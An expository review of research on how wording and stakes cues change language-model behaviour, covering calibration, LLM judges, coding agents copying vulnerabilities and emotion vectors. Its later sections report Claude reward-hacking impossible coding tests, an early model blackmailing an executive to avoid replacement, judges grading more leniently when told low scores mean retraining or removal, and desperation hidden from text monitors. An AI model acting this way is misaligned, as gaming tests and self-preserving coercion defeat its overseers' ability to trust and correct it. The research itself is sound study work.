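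A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily more cautious, either. Lei and colleagues compared 20 models and found that GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75 percent of the answerable questions, against 61 percent for the older GPT-5. But it declined to answer only 62 percent of the questions that had no proper answer, against 80 percent for GPT-5. When they weighted mistakes by their consequences, the newer model scored slightly lower overall.

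Models currently often adjust their caution badly when given abstract penalties. Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt, and the models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question. When the penalty was high, applying the formula to each model's own stated confidence would have improved all ten models' results on a very hard exam. Models can also be too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions even when its instructions set the confidence threshold at only 10 percent.

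Descriptions of concrete harm seem to work better. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) let four models decide whether to look at a safety report before launching a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. OpenAI's o3 looked in 15 percent of cases when the possible problem was negligible and 89 percent when it was severe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 51 to 98 percent. Developers should want to keep this kind of sensitivity to stakes.

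The same models reacted much less to how likely the problem was. Raising the probability from 10 to 70 percent changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points. In Tafveez's scenarios, a successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing. If a problem always led to failure, the report would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent. Requesting a report deducted up to 60 points. A model maximizing its expected score would therefore have skipped reports that deducted more than 15 points when the probability was 10 percent, and requested every report when it was 70 percent. The models became more careful when the consequences were worse, but not in proportion to the actual risk.

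### Behaving worse when little is at stake

Many duties should stay the same whatever the stakes, even though the right level of caution varies. A doctor who has made an error has to tell the patient about it, however small the harm. In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models keep to such duties. They used 24 codes of conduct and similar documents to work out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. For part of the test, they wrote a high-stakes and a low-stakes version of 18 basic situations. They also varied whether the model decided or advised, and whether the text named the profession, which made 144 scenarios.

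Such a design is difficult because severity sometimes changes which action is correct. A doctor may break a patient's confidence to prevent serious harm to someone else, so a model that discloses more in a grave case may be right to do so. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore kept both versions of each situation on the same side of any threshold at which the correct action changes, so a model that changed its action had made a mistake in at least one version.

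Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. Three language models judged whether each answer matched the professional rule, with half marks for a partial match. The twelve models scored 93.7 percent when the stakes were high and 83.4 percent when they were low. Naming the profession and changing the model's role each changed the score by only about one point.

The ten-point gap is an average over very uneven results. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also looked at each model separately for each value in each profession, which gives another 144 combinations. The typical combination had hardly any gap, but in 43 of them the gap exceeded 20 points. The model did better at high stakes in 38 of those 43 and at low stakes in the other five.

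The largest gap concerned honesty in medicine. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 percent when the omitted information had serious consequences and 8.8 percent when the consequences seemed minor. With medical confidentiality the pattern reversed, and 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 percent to 30.0 percent because it revealed things that it should have kept private. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that both results occur because the models disclose more when a situation seems more serious, which is right in the honesty scenarios but wrong in the confidentiality scenarios. If they are right, high stakes make these models more likely to disclose information whether or not they should, rather than more conscientious.

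A developer should worry about poor behaviour at low stakes even though each case does little harm. Most requests to a chatbot are about ordinary matters and mention no consequences, so they are probably closer to the low-stakes version. A developer who tests a model only on dramatic scenarios will overestimate how well it behaves the rest of the time. The person withholding a fact is also badly placed to judge whether it is trivial, since a patient may know of a complication that makes it important. And if a model is candid only when the matter sounds serious, users learn to exaggerate. In the confidentiality scenarios, the same exaggeration would get them information they should not have.

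The low-stakes behaviour could just be common sense, since many sensible doctors would not bother a patient with a slip that made no difference. The reference answers come from Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's reading of the codes, and no practising professional checked them. Results for individual pairings of value and profession are also fragile. The twelve pairings have an average of only one and a half situations each, so one badly written story could produce an enormous gap. In national security, the panel's scores showed a 78-point gap for protecting an institution's secrets, but the scores from one of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed almost none.

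The overall gap is more robust. It stays between 7.1 and 12.3 points when any one of the 18 situations is left out, and between 9.2 and 11.3 points when any one judge is used alone. It may not hold for the best current models, though, because the twelve models tested included several old open ones and none of the strongest.

### Judges who know what their verdict will cause

In other work, stakes should have no effect. Companies use language models to grade the answers of other models, for example to decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models each judge all of 1,520 replies, some harmless, some plainly harmful and some borderline, under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral. The other three gave one consequence each for the models being evaluated, which would be retrained if they scored low, permanently removed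 if they scored low, or released to millions of users if they scored high.

None of this affects whether a particular reply is harmful. A teacher who passes a failing exam because the student would otherwise lose a scholarship has still graded it wrongly. The prospect of release to millions of people might justify a stricter judge, because a missed danger would reach more of them, but it can't justify a more lenient one.

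The judges mostly became more lenient, even when told about the release. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1 percent of one set of borderline replies as unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3 percent when high scores would lead to release. This was the largest shift in 72 comparisons on two collections of safety questions, so it probably overstates the true effect. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the different judges and prompts. Their detailed results for the same two collections give smaller averages, between 0.3 and 2.6 points, although all nine are still towards leniency. Judges were more lenient in 46 of the 72 comparisons, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10.

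The neutral prompt was also much shorter than the others, which each added a passage about a safety programme, an audit or a release decision. No prompt added a neutral passage of similar length, so ordinary sensitivity to wording may explain part of the shift.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 judge's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account, and found none in 4,560 judgments. The search itself may have failed, because its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful material. Either way, a developer who wants to find this fault should compare verdicts on identical replies, because the fault may not show in the reasoning.

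### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a set of conditions a model has to meet before its developer releases it. An acceptance test for reactions to wording could have four parts.

| Part | What the tester compares | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | The new model and the previous one | Correctness has not fallen |
| Irrelevant stakes | The same task with and without a sentence such as the one about losing a job | Correctness stays within an agreed margin, even with the worst wording |
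| Relevant stakes | The same task with minor and with serious consequences | Correctness is equal, and caution rises in the ways that the tester wrote down beforehand |
| Repeated runs | Several answers to every prompt | The share of prompts answered correctly every time is above an agreed minimum |

The first part rules out a model that treats all wordings equally by doing equally badly on all of them. The second and third are needed together because a model that ignores every mention of consequences would pass the second and fail the third, while a model that adds warnings and questions whenever anyone sounds worried might do the reverse. The tester has to decide in advance which of these two parts each pair of prompts belongs to, using the rule about the competent, careful person. Pairs about professional duties also need the precaution that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took, so that a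 change in severity doesn't change the correct action.

The wordings should be held out from both training and the choice between fixes. Otherwise the test could miss a model that has learned to ignore "this is very important to my career" but still reacts to "my boss is furious". If language models grade the answers, the developer should give them the task without the stakes sentence, since Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that it could sway them too.

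For the repeated runs, there is a ready-made score. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple formatting rule. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. They ran each prompt six times and calculated the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, would all be correct. If c of n runs were correct, the chance for k runs is

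C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A prompt with five correct runs out of six gets 5/15, or 33 percent. The score for a family is the product of its four prompt scores, so a single mistake in 24 runs lowers it from 100 to 33 percent.

This harsh measure separates models that otherwise look alike. The five best of the 18 models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try. When all 16 runs in a family had to be correct, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

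| Model | One try (%) | All 16 runs in a family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

About half of the shortfall across all the models came from prompts that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from prompts that it got wrong on only some runs. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of their four prompts, so a model could be right every time on three versions of an easy task and still fail on the fourth.

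These figures measure more than sensitivity to wording. The variants could differ in names, order or details of a picture, and sometimes had different correct answers. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which was presumably harder. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so models should do better on everyday requests. Misreading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and on families without images, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent. The exam doesn't test stakes cues, so a developer would have to apply its scoring method to pairs like those in the table of requests.

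Taking the lowest of eleven noisy scores as the score for the worst wording makes a model look worse than it is, just as picking the highest made the emotional sentences of 2023 look better than they were. A tester can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the worst wording and the other half to score it.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none. The tester should set a margin, say two percentage points, and pass the model only if the whole range of plausible values for the gap between the two wordings' scores lies inside it. If a model gets 95 percent right with both wordings, measuring the gap to within plus or minus two points takes about 900 independent answers per wording. Showing that the gap itself is smaller than two points usually takes more.

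Finally, the amount of reasoning has to be the same for every wording tested. When Kelly and colleagues changed Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high, its score for whole families rose from 63.1 to 80.5 percent. A tester who compared wordings at different settings could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the wording.

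## Why wording changes the answer: what a model infers from its training text

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know why a model reacts to irrelevant wording. The main explanation starts from pretraining, when the model learns to predict text by both experts and beginners, only some of whom checked their work.

Suppose a homework answer in the corpus opens with a wrong formula and two misspellings. It will probably contain more mistakes, so a model that predicts further mistakes will do better on the rest than one that predicts a flawless derivation. After a page from a good textbook, the opposite is true. The model therefore predicts text better if it infers from the opening what kind of text it is and continues accordingly. A hidden property such as the author's skill or purpose is called a latent factor. Nobody has to label the documents with it, because the model can infer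 it from the words.

When someone uses the finished model, the prompt takes the place of the document's opening. It is both a request and evidence about the latent factor. A badly spelled question may get the sort of answer that tends to follow such questions in the training text. A sentence about stakes or feelings could work the same way.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, give this account a precise form. Write s for the prompt, x for the continuation and τ for the latent factor. The best possible predictor then gives the continuation the probability

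p(x | s) = Σ p(x | τ) p(τ | s), where p(τ | s) = p(τ) p(s | τ) / p(s),

and the sum runs over all values of τ. Here p(τ) is how common each kind of text was in training, and p(s | τ) is how likely that kind of text is to contain the prompt. The predictor weights each kind of author by these two numbers and averages what the different authors would write next. Since this is the ideal that training approaches, a larger or better-trained model would still react to the evidence in a prompt.

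### Two coins

Wenliang and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced text with coin flips so that they could calculate the best prompt exactly. In one example, half of the training sequences come entirely from a coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time, and the other half entirely from a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A predictor trained on these sequences can be prompted only with more flips, and the problem is to choose flips that make it behave like the 70 percent coin.

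A run of heads is stronger evidence for the 70 percent coin than an equally long typical sample with about 70 percent heads. A head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely to come from the 70 percent coin as from the 20 percent coin, and a tail is only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. The odds start out even, so after *a* heads and *b* tails they are 3.5ᵃ × 0.375ᵇ to 1 in favour of the 70 percent coin. Five heads make the odds about 525 to 1.

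| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin (%) | Predicted chance of heads on the next flip (%) | Share of five-flip runs from the 70% coin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 99.8 | 69.9 | 16.8 |
| Four heads, one tail | 98.3 | 69.1 | 36.0 |
| Three heads, two tails | 85.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Two heads, three tails | 39.2 | 39.6 | 13.2 |

The best five-flip prompt is five heads, even though the 70 percent coin produces that only about one time in six. Tails are common with that coin but more common with the other, so including one weakens the evidence. With ten flips, the best prompt is ten heads, which the coin produces less than 3 percent of the time. About 16 percent of genuine five-flip samples from the 70 percent coin contain two heads or fewer, which makes the predictor favour the wrong coin.

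A different training mix would change the best prompt for the same task. If every possible bias were equally common among the training coins, the predicted chance of heads would be (a + 1)/(L + 2), where a is the number of heads in L flips. Five heads would give 86 percent, which is far too high, while four heads and a tail would give 71 percent. So the best prompt for one predictor is a poor one for the other.

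The results are stranger when no training coin matches the target. Suppose the user wants the two-coin predictor to give heads a 60 percent chance on the next flip. The best prompt of up to ten flips is five heads and five tails. It makes the predictor about 80 percent sure of the 70 percent coin, so the weighted average of the two coins is 59.8 percent. This averaging fails for long continuations, because every training sequence came from one coin and the predictor soon settles on one of them. Wenliang and colleagues found that the best prompt changes erratically as the continuation gets longer and finally becomes all heads, since the 70 percent coin is the closest to the target.

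### Why effective prompts look odd

Users naturally judge a prompt by how well it describes the task. On this account, its effect also depends on which other kinds of text it makes less likely, which depends on training text that users usually can't see. A strange phrase may work because it is rare in the wrong kind of text, much as a run of heads is rare for the coin that lands heads 20 percent of the time.

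Even showing the model an expert's work can be a poor way to get expert work from it. In another experiment, Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Some players chose at random, some followed a nearly optimal strategy, and the rest fell in between. Each record showed eight plays, followed by 300 by the same player on new machines, so the first eight were useful only as evidence of the player's skill.

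The researchers then tried every possible eight-play prompt. Prompts taken from the expert earned less than the best ones, and less even than a handwritten prompt in which the player never explored the alternatives. The best prompts showed a player sticking to a machine that clearly paid more. Skill is presumably more obvious in an easy game like this than in a hard one, because an expert who is still exploring looks rather like someone choosing at random. The best prompt also earned the same return as an expert's demonstration four times as long.

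Some of this carried over to real language models. Wenliang and colleagues further trained GPT-2 and a small Gemma 3 model on film reviews, then measured which short openings best prepared each model to predict positive or negative reviews. Gemma's best openings mostly made sense, such as "An easy 10 out of 10" for positive reviews. But for GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it" was among the best openings for both positive and negative reviews.

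It took 1,000 to 2,000 reviews to have an even chance of identifying the best opening, but automatic prompt searches often use about 200 examples. Many openings scored almost the same, so a small sample could easily produce a different winner each time.

Wenliang and colleagues are careful not to claim that the coins explain too much about large models. Coin flips are a drastic simplification, and, unlike word order, their order doesn't matter. The theory also leaves out post-training. A chatbot can follow a plain request for a sequence with 70 percent heads, but the coin predictor cannot. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may make prompting easier by evening out the biases that pretraining leaves. A proper test would require pretraining language models on corpora whose latent factors the researchers control.

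### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Computer code is the clearest natural case, because its quality varies with its author and people can test whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories. Codex wrote faulty code more often when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code.

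Larger versions wrote better code overall, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts grew with size. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes this to unwanted imitation. In the training text, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by more bugs, and models that predict text better reproduce that pattern more closely. Pretraining rewards the most likely code, even though the user wants the most correct code the model can write.

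However, a model might write worse code after a buggy prompt without imitating the bugs. Models tend to do worse on input unlike their training data, so Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy prompts were merely unfamiliar.

The model may also continue as if the bug were not there. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed one operator in the first part of a correct program, for instance a plus to a minus, and had models write the rest. The success rate of one model, CodeGen-2B, fell from 54.9 to 3.1 percent, lower than the 9.3 percent it scored with no partial program at all. In 90 percent of cases the model wrote the same ending as it had before the change, whereas a model that had inferred a careless author would have written something different. Repeating the usual ending normally led to failure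 because the researchers had kept only altered programs that fail with their original ending.

Memorised training text is another possible cause. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from the history of public Java projects, giving them the code up to the line that had once been faulty. GPT-4 produced the corrected line exactly in 12.27 percent of cases, against 29.85 percent for similar lines with no history of bugs. GPT-4o wrote the old bug word for word 152 times and the correction 151 times. Of the lines it wrote that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83 percent were exact copies of the bug, compared with about 40 percent across the seven models.

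But the prompts in that trial stopped just before the bug, so the models were not responding to bad code in the prompt. These well-known projects were probably in their training data. Memorization may not fully explain the bugs, though, because *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that StarCoder2 models produced buggy versions more often than corrected ones, even when only the corrected version was in their training data. Perhaps bugs that get past their authors tend to look more natural than the corrections.

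The evidence is stronger when a particular error is followed by more errors of the same type. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, had CodeGen models complete 100,000 functions from public repositories, then used an automatic checker to find errors such as undefined names and unused variables. If the code above the function contained one type of error, the completion was 7 to 200 times as likely to contain it too, depending on the type. The files were unaltered, though, so something else about a file could have encouraged both errors.

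### A test on current coding agents

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by changing the surrounding code themselves. They took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, such as reading past the end of a block of data. They blanked out the code there and asked an agent to write it from a description. They used two versions of each project, and similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check in only one of them. The description was identical in both, and the researchers tested each result with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

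All five agents wrote less secure code in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results fell from 91 to 42 percent, and the average drop across the agents was 35.4 percentage points. The test covered only 20 tasks, so the average could be rather different for other projects. The five agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models have this weakness too.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time, but they almost never warned the user about it before being asked. 76.5 percent of their explanations described following similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment's results.

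A second experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some evidence of what the agents were inferring. Three agents wrote web applications in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, existing insecure applications lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. But insecure applications whose kinds of flaws couldn't occur in the new application had only small and inconsistent effects.

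This result suggests that the agents pick up how a project does one specific thing. It counts against the idea that they infer the project's programmers are careless in general. It also counts against the idea that bad code does harm merely because it is unfamiliar, since any unfamiliar code should then do harm. The evidence is limited, because even the relevant flaws had modest effects in this experiment, and nobody repeated the comparison on the C and C++ tasks, where the effects were large.

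Someone who favours the inference account could reply that the latent factor is narrower than skill, for example whether this project checks the length of its input. That may well be right, but if every reaction to wording can be attributed to some latent factor, no evidence could show the account to be wrong. It becomes testable when a researcher names the factor in advance and shows that it varies in the training text as the explanation requires.

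These results also don't show that pretraining alone is responsible. Programmers usually want new code to match the old, and post-training may well reward agents for matching it. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap on the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in the secure version of the projects but only 68 percent of the time in the insecure version. In the web experiment, good neighbouring code helped less when agents were warned about bugs than when they were told to follow its style, so the warning apparently made them rely less on existing code of any quality.

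### Distances inside the model

Wenliang and colleagues describe what a good predictor should do, while Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens inside a model when two prompts mean the same thing. A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the final layer's hidden state.

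Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings of a question, and π(y | h) the probability of the answer y. If the two states are close together, then approximately

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor on the right measures how steeply the answer's log probability changes as the hidden state moves. The second is the distance between the two states. If either factor were close to zero, the answer would have nearly the same probability under both wordings.

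Liu and Chu put 500 questions from each of several tests into 12 templates and ran them through 11 models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal states for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The first factor shrank, but too little to stop the product from rising. Typing errors generally pushed the states furthest apart, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. An image classifier they examined for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models fail to group equivalent prompts and have to learn each wording separately.

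To check that distance matters, they steered the model by running one prompt up to a chosen layer, replacing its hidden state with the state from the other wording, and letting the remaining layers finish the calculation. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without steering. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 means one wording makes the answer about 12 times as probable as the other does, and a gap of 0.73 means about twice as probable.

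Some reduction was almost guaranteed, because the intervention copies part of one calculation into the other. Copying the final state would remove the gap completely in any model. The check confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states but doesn't explain why they differ. The inequality only sets an upper limit on the difference, and a high limit doesn't make the difference large. It is also an approximation for states that are close together, so it is doubtful at a distance of 70. The comparison with the image classifier is shaky because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a standard length before measuring distances but used the raw states of the language models. Part of the growth could reflect larger numbers in later layers.

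The two accounts mostly describe different levels. If two wordings are evidence for different kinds of text, a model that uses this evidence has to represent them differently, so one would expect the distance between them to grow inside the model. For example, some of Liu and Chu's templates end with "Answer:", after which a single letter is the natural next token. Others end with the last of the options, after which a line break or a full sentence would be just as natural. A person sees the same question in both, but a good text predictor should represent them differently. An image classifier has no such reason to separate two pictures of a cat, because the correct output is the same for both.

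The two explanations differ over reactions to wording that reflect no pattern in the corpus. If a model learns each wording separately, it may have learned one better than another by chance. More training might remove that error, whereas Wenliang and colleagues' ideal predictor stays sensitive to wording however long it trains. To tell which explanation applies, a researcher could look up what follows each wording in the training corpus. If better answers tend to follow one of them, the model has probably inferred something real about the text. Otherwise, the reaction is more likely an accident of training. The first result would give a developer reason to change the corpus or label its documents by quality, and the second would give reason to train the model on many wordings of the same request.

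## Where the reaction to stakes comes from

It is easy to see why buggy code in a prompt might lead a model to write more buggy code. A model's reaction to stakes cues is harder to explain, because the person who writes "my job depends on this" is usually not the one who does the work. The model could have acquired this reaction in at least four ways, and more than one may apply.

People may write more carefully when more depends on the result. Engineers, for example, check a safety manual more thoroughly than a forum post. If such documents tend to mention the consequences of a mistake, a model trained to predict text could learn to write carefully after a mention of them. But novels, news reports and online confessions describe people who panic or cheat under pressure, so a model could just as well learn to behave badly under pressure.

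Post-training could also create the reaction. The people who compare answers for a developer may prefer a longer reply with more warnings when a request sounds serious. One common form of preference training pushes the model towards higher-rated answers but penalises it for moving far from its starting point. Ideally, this multiplies the odds of giving reply A instead of reply B by

exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β],

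where r is the reward for each reply and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose β is 0.5, and a cautious reply earns one point more than a brief one if the request sounds serious but nothing extra otherwise. Training then makes the cautious reply e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the brief one, but only for serious-sounding requests. The model would end up reacting to seriousness even if it had not done so before.

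Finally, the model may just be following instructions. A user who writes "try as hard as you can" is asking for more effort, and developers train assistants to do what users ask.

| Possible cause | Wording that should set it off | Expected change in the output | Stage at which it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human work accompanies high stakes | Mentions of consequences like those in carefully checked documents | More correct answers | Pretraining |
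| Human panic or cheating accompanies pressure | Threats, deadlines, repeated failure | More shortcuts and mistakes | Pretraining |
| Raters or rewards favoured longer, more cautious replies to serious requests | Anything that makes the request sound serious | More length and more warnings, but not necessarily more correct answers | Preference training |
| Compliance with an instruction | A request for effort, with or without a reason | Better work where effort helps, and less work after "don't bother" | Mostly instruction fine-tuning |

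The trials on finished assistants fit compliance best. In Zhou and Ackerman's trial, the exhortation improved writing but the preferred outcomes did not. Incident reports written for a preferred outcome were only 1.6 words longer than those written for a less preferred one, although the preferred outcome often meant saving more lives. If raters had taught these models to write more whenever more was at stake, we would expect a bigger difference. But this is a weak test, because the lives had nothing to do with the report and raters may have rewarded caution only where a bad answer could hurt the user. No published study seems to have measured whether human raters favour longer or more cautious answers more strongly when a request is serious.

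Post-training may make how well models write depend on the consequences. The harmful outcomes that worsened the models' writing were ones Zhou and Ackerman had picked because developers had probably trained models against them. But they didn't run the same prompts on models before post-training.

Nahum and colleagues also leave the origin open. They asked 162 people how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do each of 60 tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with the answers about humans (0.47) and about AI systems (0.39), although the two sets of answers did not correlate with each other. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of AI. Nahum and colleagues suggest that models learn about human motivation from pretraining text and pick up expectations about AI in later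 stages. Even if that is right, it explains only the models' ratings, and the statements that raised those ratings did not reliably improve the models' work.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

These causes are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so researchers have also looked inside models. The most detailed work is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026). It identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". To find these patterns, the researchers had Claude write short stories about characters who experience each emotion, then recorded the model's activations as it read the stories back.

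The steps of the extraction appear in more detail in a replication by Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. There are 100 story topics and 12 stories for every combination of topic and emotion, which makes 205,200 stories. For each story, the researcher averages the model's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion is usually clear. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion e gives mₑ. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions, m, removes what the stories have in common:

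uₑ = mₑ − m.

Some of what remains may still have nothing to do with emotion. The researcher therefore runs emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, finds the main directions p₁, …, p_K in which their hidden states vary, and keeps enough of them to cover half of the variation. Removing these directions gives the emotion vector:

vₑ = uₑ − Σ (uₑ · pₖ) pₖ.

Because every emotion is paired with the same 100 topics, the vector for "afraid" shouldn't merely reflect frightening subjects. Researchers can measure how strongly the vector is active while the model reads or writes, or add it to the model's hidden states to steer the model.

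The reaction to stakes could still come from frightening words. To check this, Anthropic used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose increased to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so the vectors evidently depended on what the dose could do to someone, which a careful person would also consider.

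Hollowell's results on another model also suggest that the vectors are not word detectors. In documents that contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. However, at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own, so where a vector peaks is a poor guide to what it represents.

### Steering towards desperation

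Anthropic then tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one set of tasks, Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. Claude found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work for other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed.

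That is only a correlation, so the researchers steered the model. Adding the "desperate" vector made reward hacking more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

They did the same in a scenario where Claude works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time. The "desperate" vector raised that rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

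Other emotions had less obvious effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so removing all anxiety from a model might make it behave worse.

When the researchers weakened "calm", Claude cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, so a developer who monitors only the text could miss the problem.

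Results from an open model offer some support for this. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, Gemma 3 12B faced a similar shutdown scenario and chose blackmail about two thirds of the time. Steering the model along a "desperate versus calm" direction in its internal activity raised or lowered that rate. The standard steering methods didn't work with a different direction, which showed whether the model would go on to blackmail. So a researcher who can read something from a model's internal activity can't necessarily use it to control the model.

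### Why pressure could worsen conduct

A stakes cue makes success more important without specifying what counts as success. The added pressure could plausibly make a model check its work more and try more times if the task has an honest solution, but if there is none, the model can appear successful only by taking a shortcut. A user who tells a coding agent "I'll be fired if these tests don't pass" might therefore get more persistence on a solvable problem and a program that games the tests on an unsolvable one. People respond to pressure in both ways, so a model could have learned both from human text.

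But Anthropic's experiments don't show that a user's plea has this effect. The "desperate" vector also became active when Claude read desperate emails from other people, and it reflected Claude's own situation only when Claude wrote its response. A sentence about losing a job might therefore activate the vector as a description of the user, without changing the quality of the work. The steering experiments don't test this, because the researchers added the vector directly, possibly more strongly than any ordinary prompt would. Their results also concern cheating and blackmail, so they aren't evidence that desperation makes a model work harder.

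Some everyday situations activate the vector without steering. For example, it became active late in a coding session when Claude was reasoning about how much of its token budget it had used. This might help explain why Claude Fable 5 sometimes proposes to stop work when it sees a countdown of its remaining space, but that is a guess.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour, but says the findings do not show whether the model has subjective experiences. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also questions part of the functional comparison. It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the patterns in Claude are consistent. It also argues that emotion in animals and people reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's patterns change the output without doing this. If that criticism is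 right, a model in a "desperate" state may not have the extra drive that a desperate person may have, so a claim that pressure increases its effort would need separate evidence.

### What the base models show

Anthropic concludes that Claude inherited the emotion vectors from pretraining and that post-training changed how they activate. It explains that predicting human text requires some grasp of emotion, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Post-training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

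Hollowell tested part of this on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no post-training. Its 171 emotion vectors differed most along a line running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, as in Claude. Positions along this line correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. So a model can have an organised representation of emotions without assistant training.

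This is evidence that the representations come from pretraining, but not yet that the behaviour does, because Hollowell didn't steer the model. Much of the structure was already present in the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context, so part of it may come from which words tend to appear together. The axis from calm to excited emotions, which seems important for a contrast between "calm" and "desperate", matched human ratings only in the later layers and only with all 171 emotions included, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

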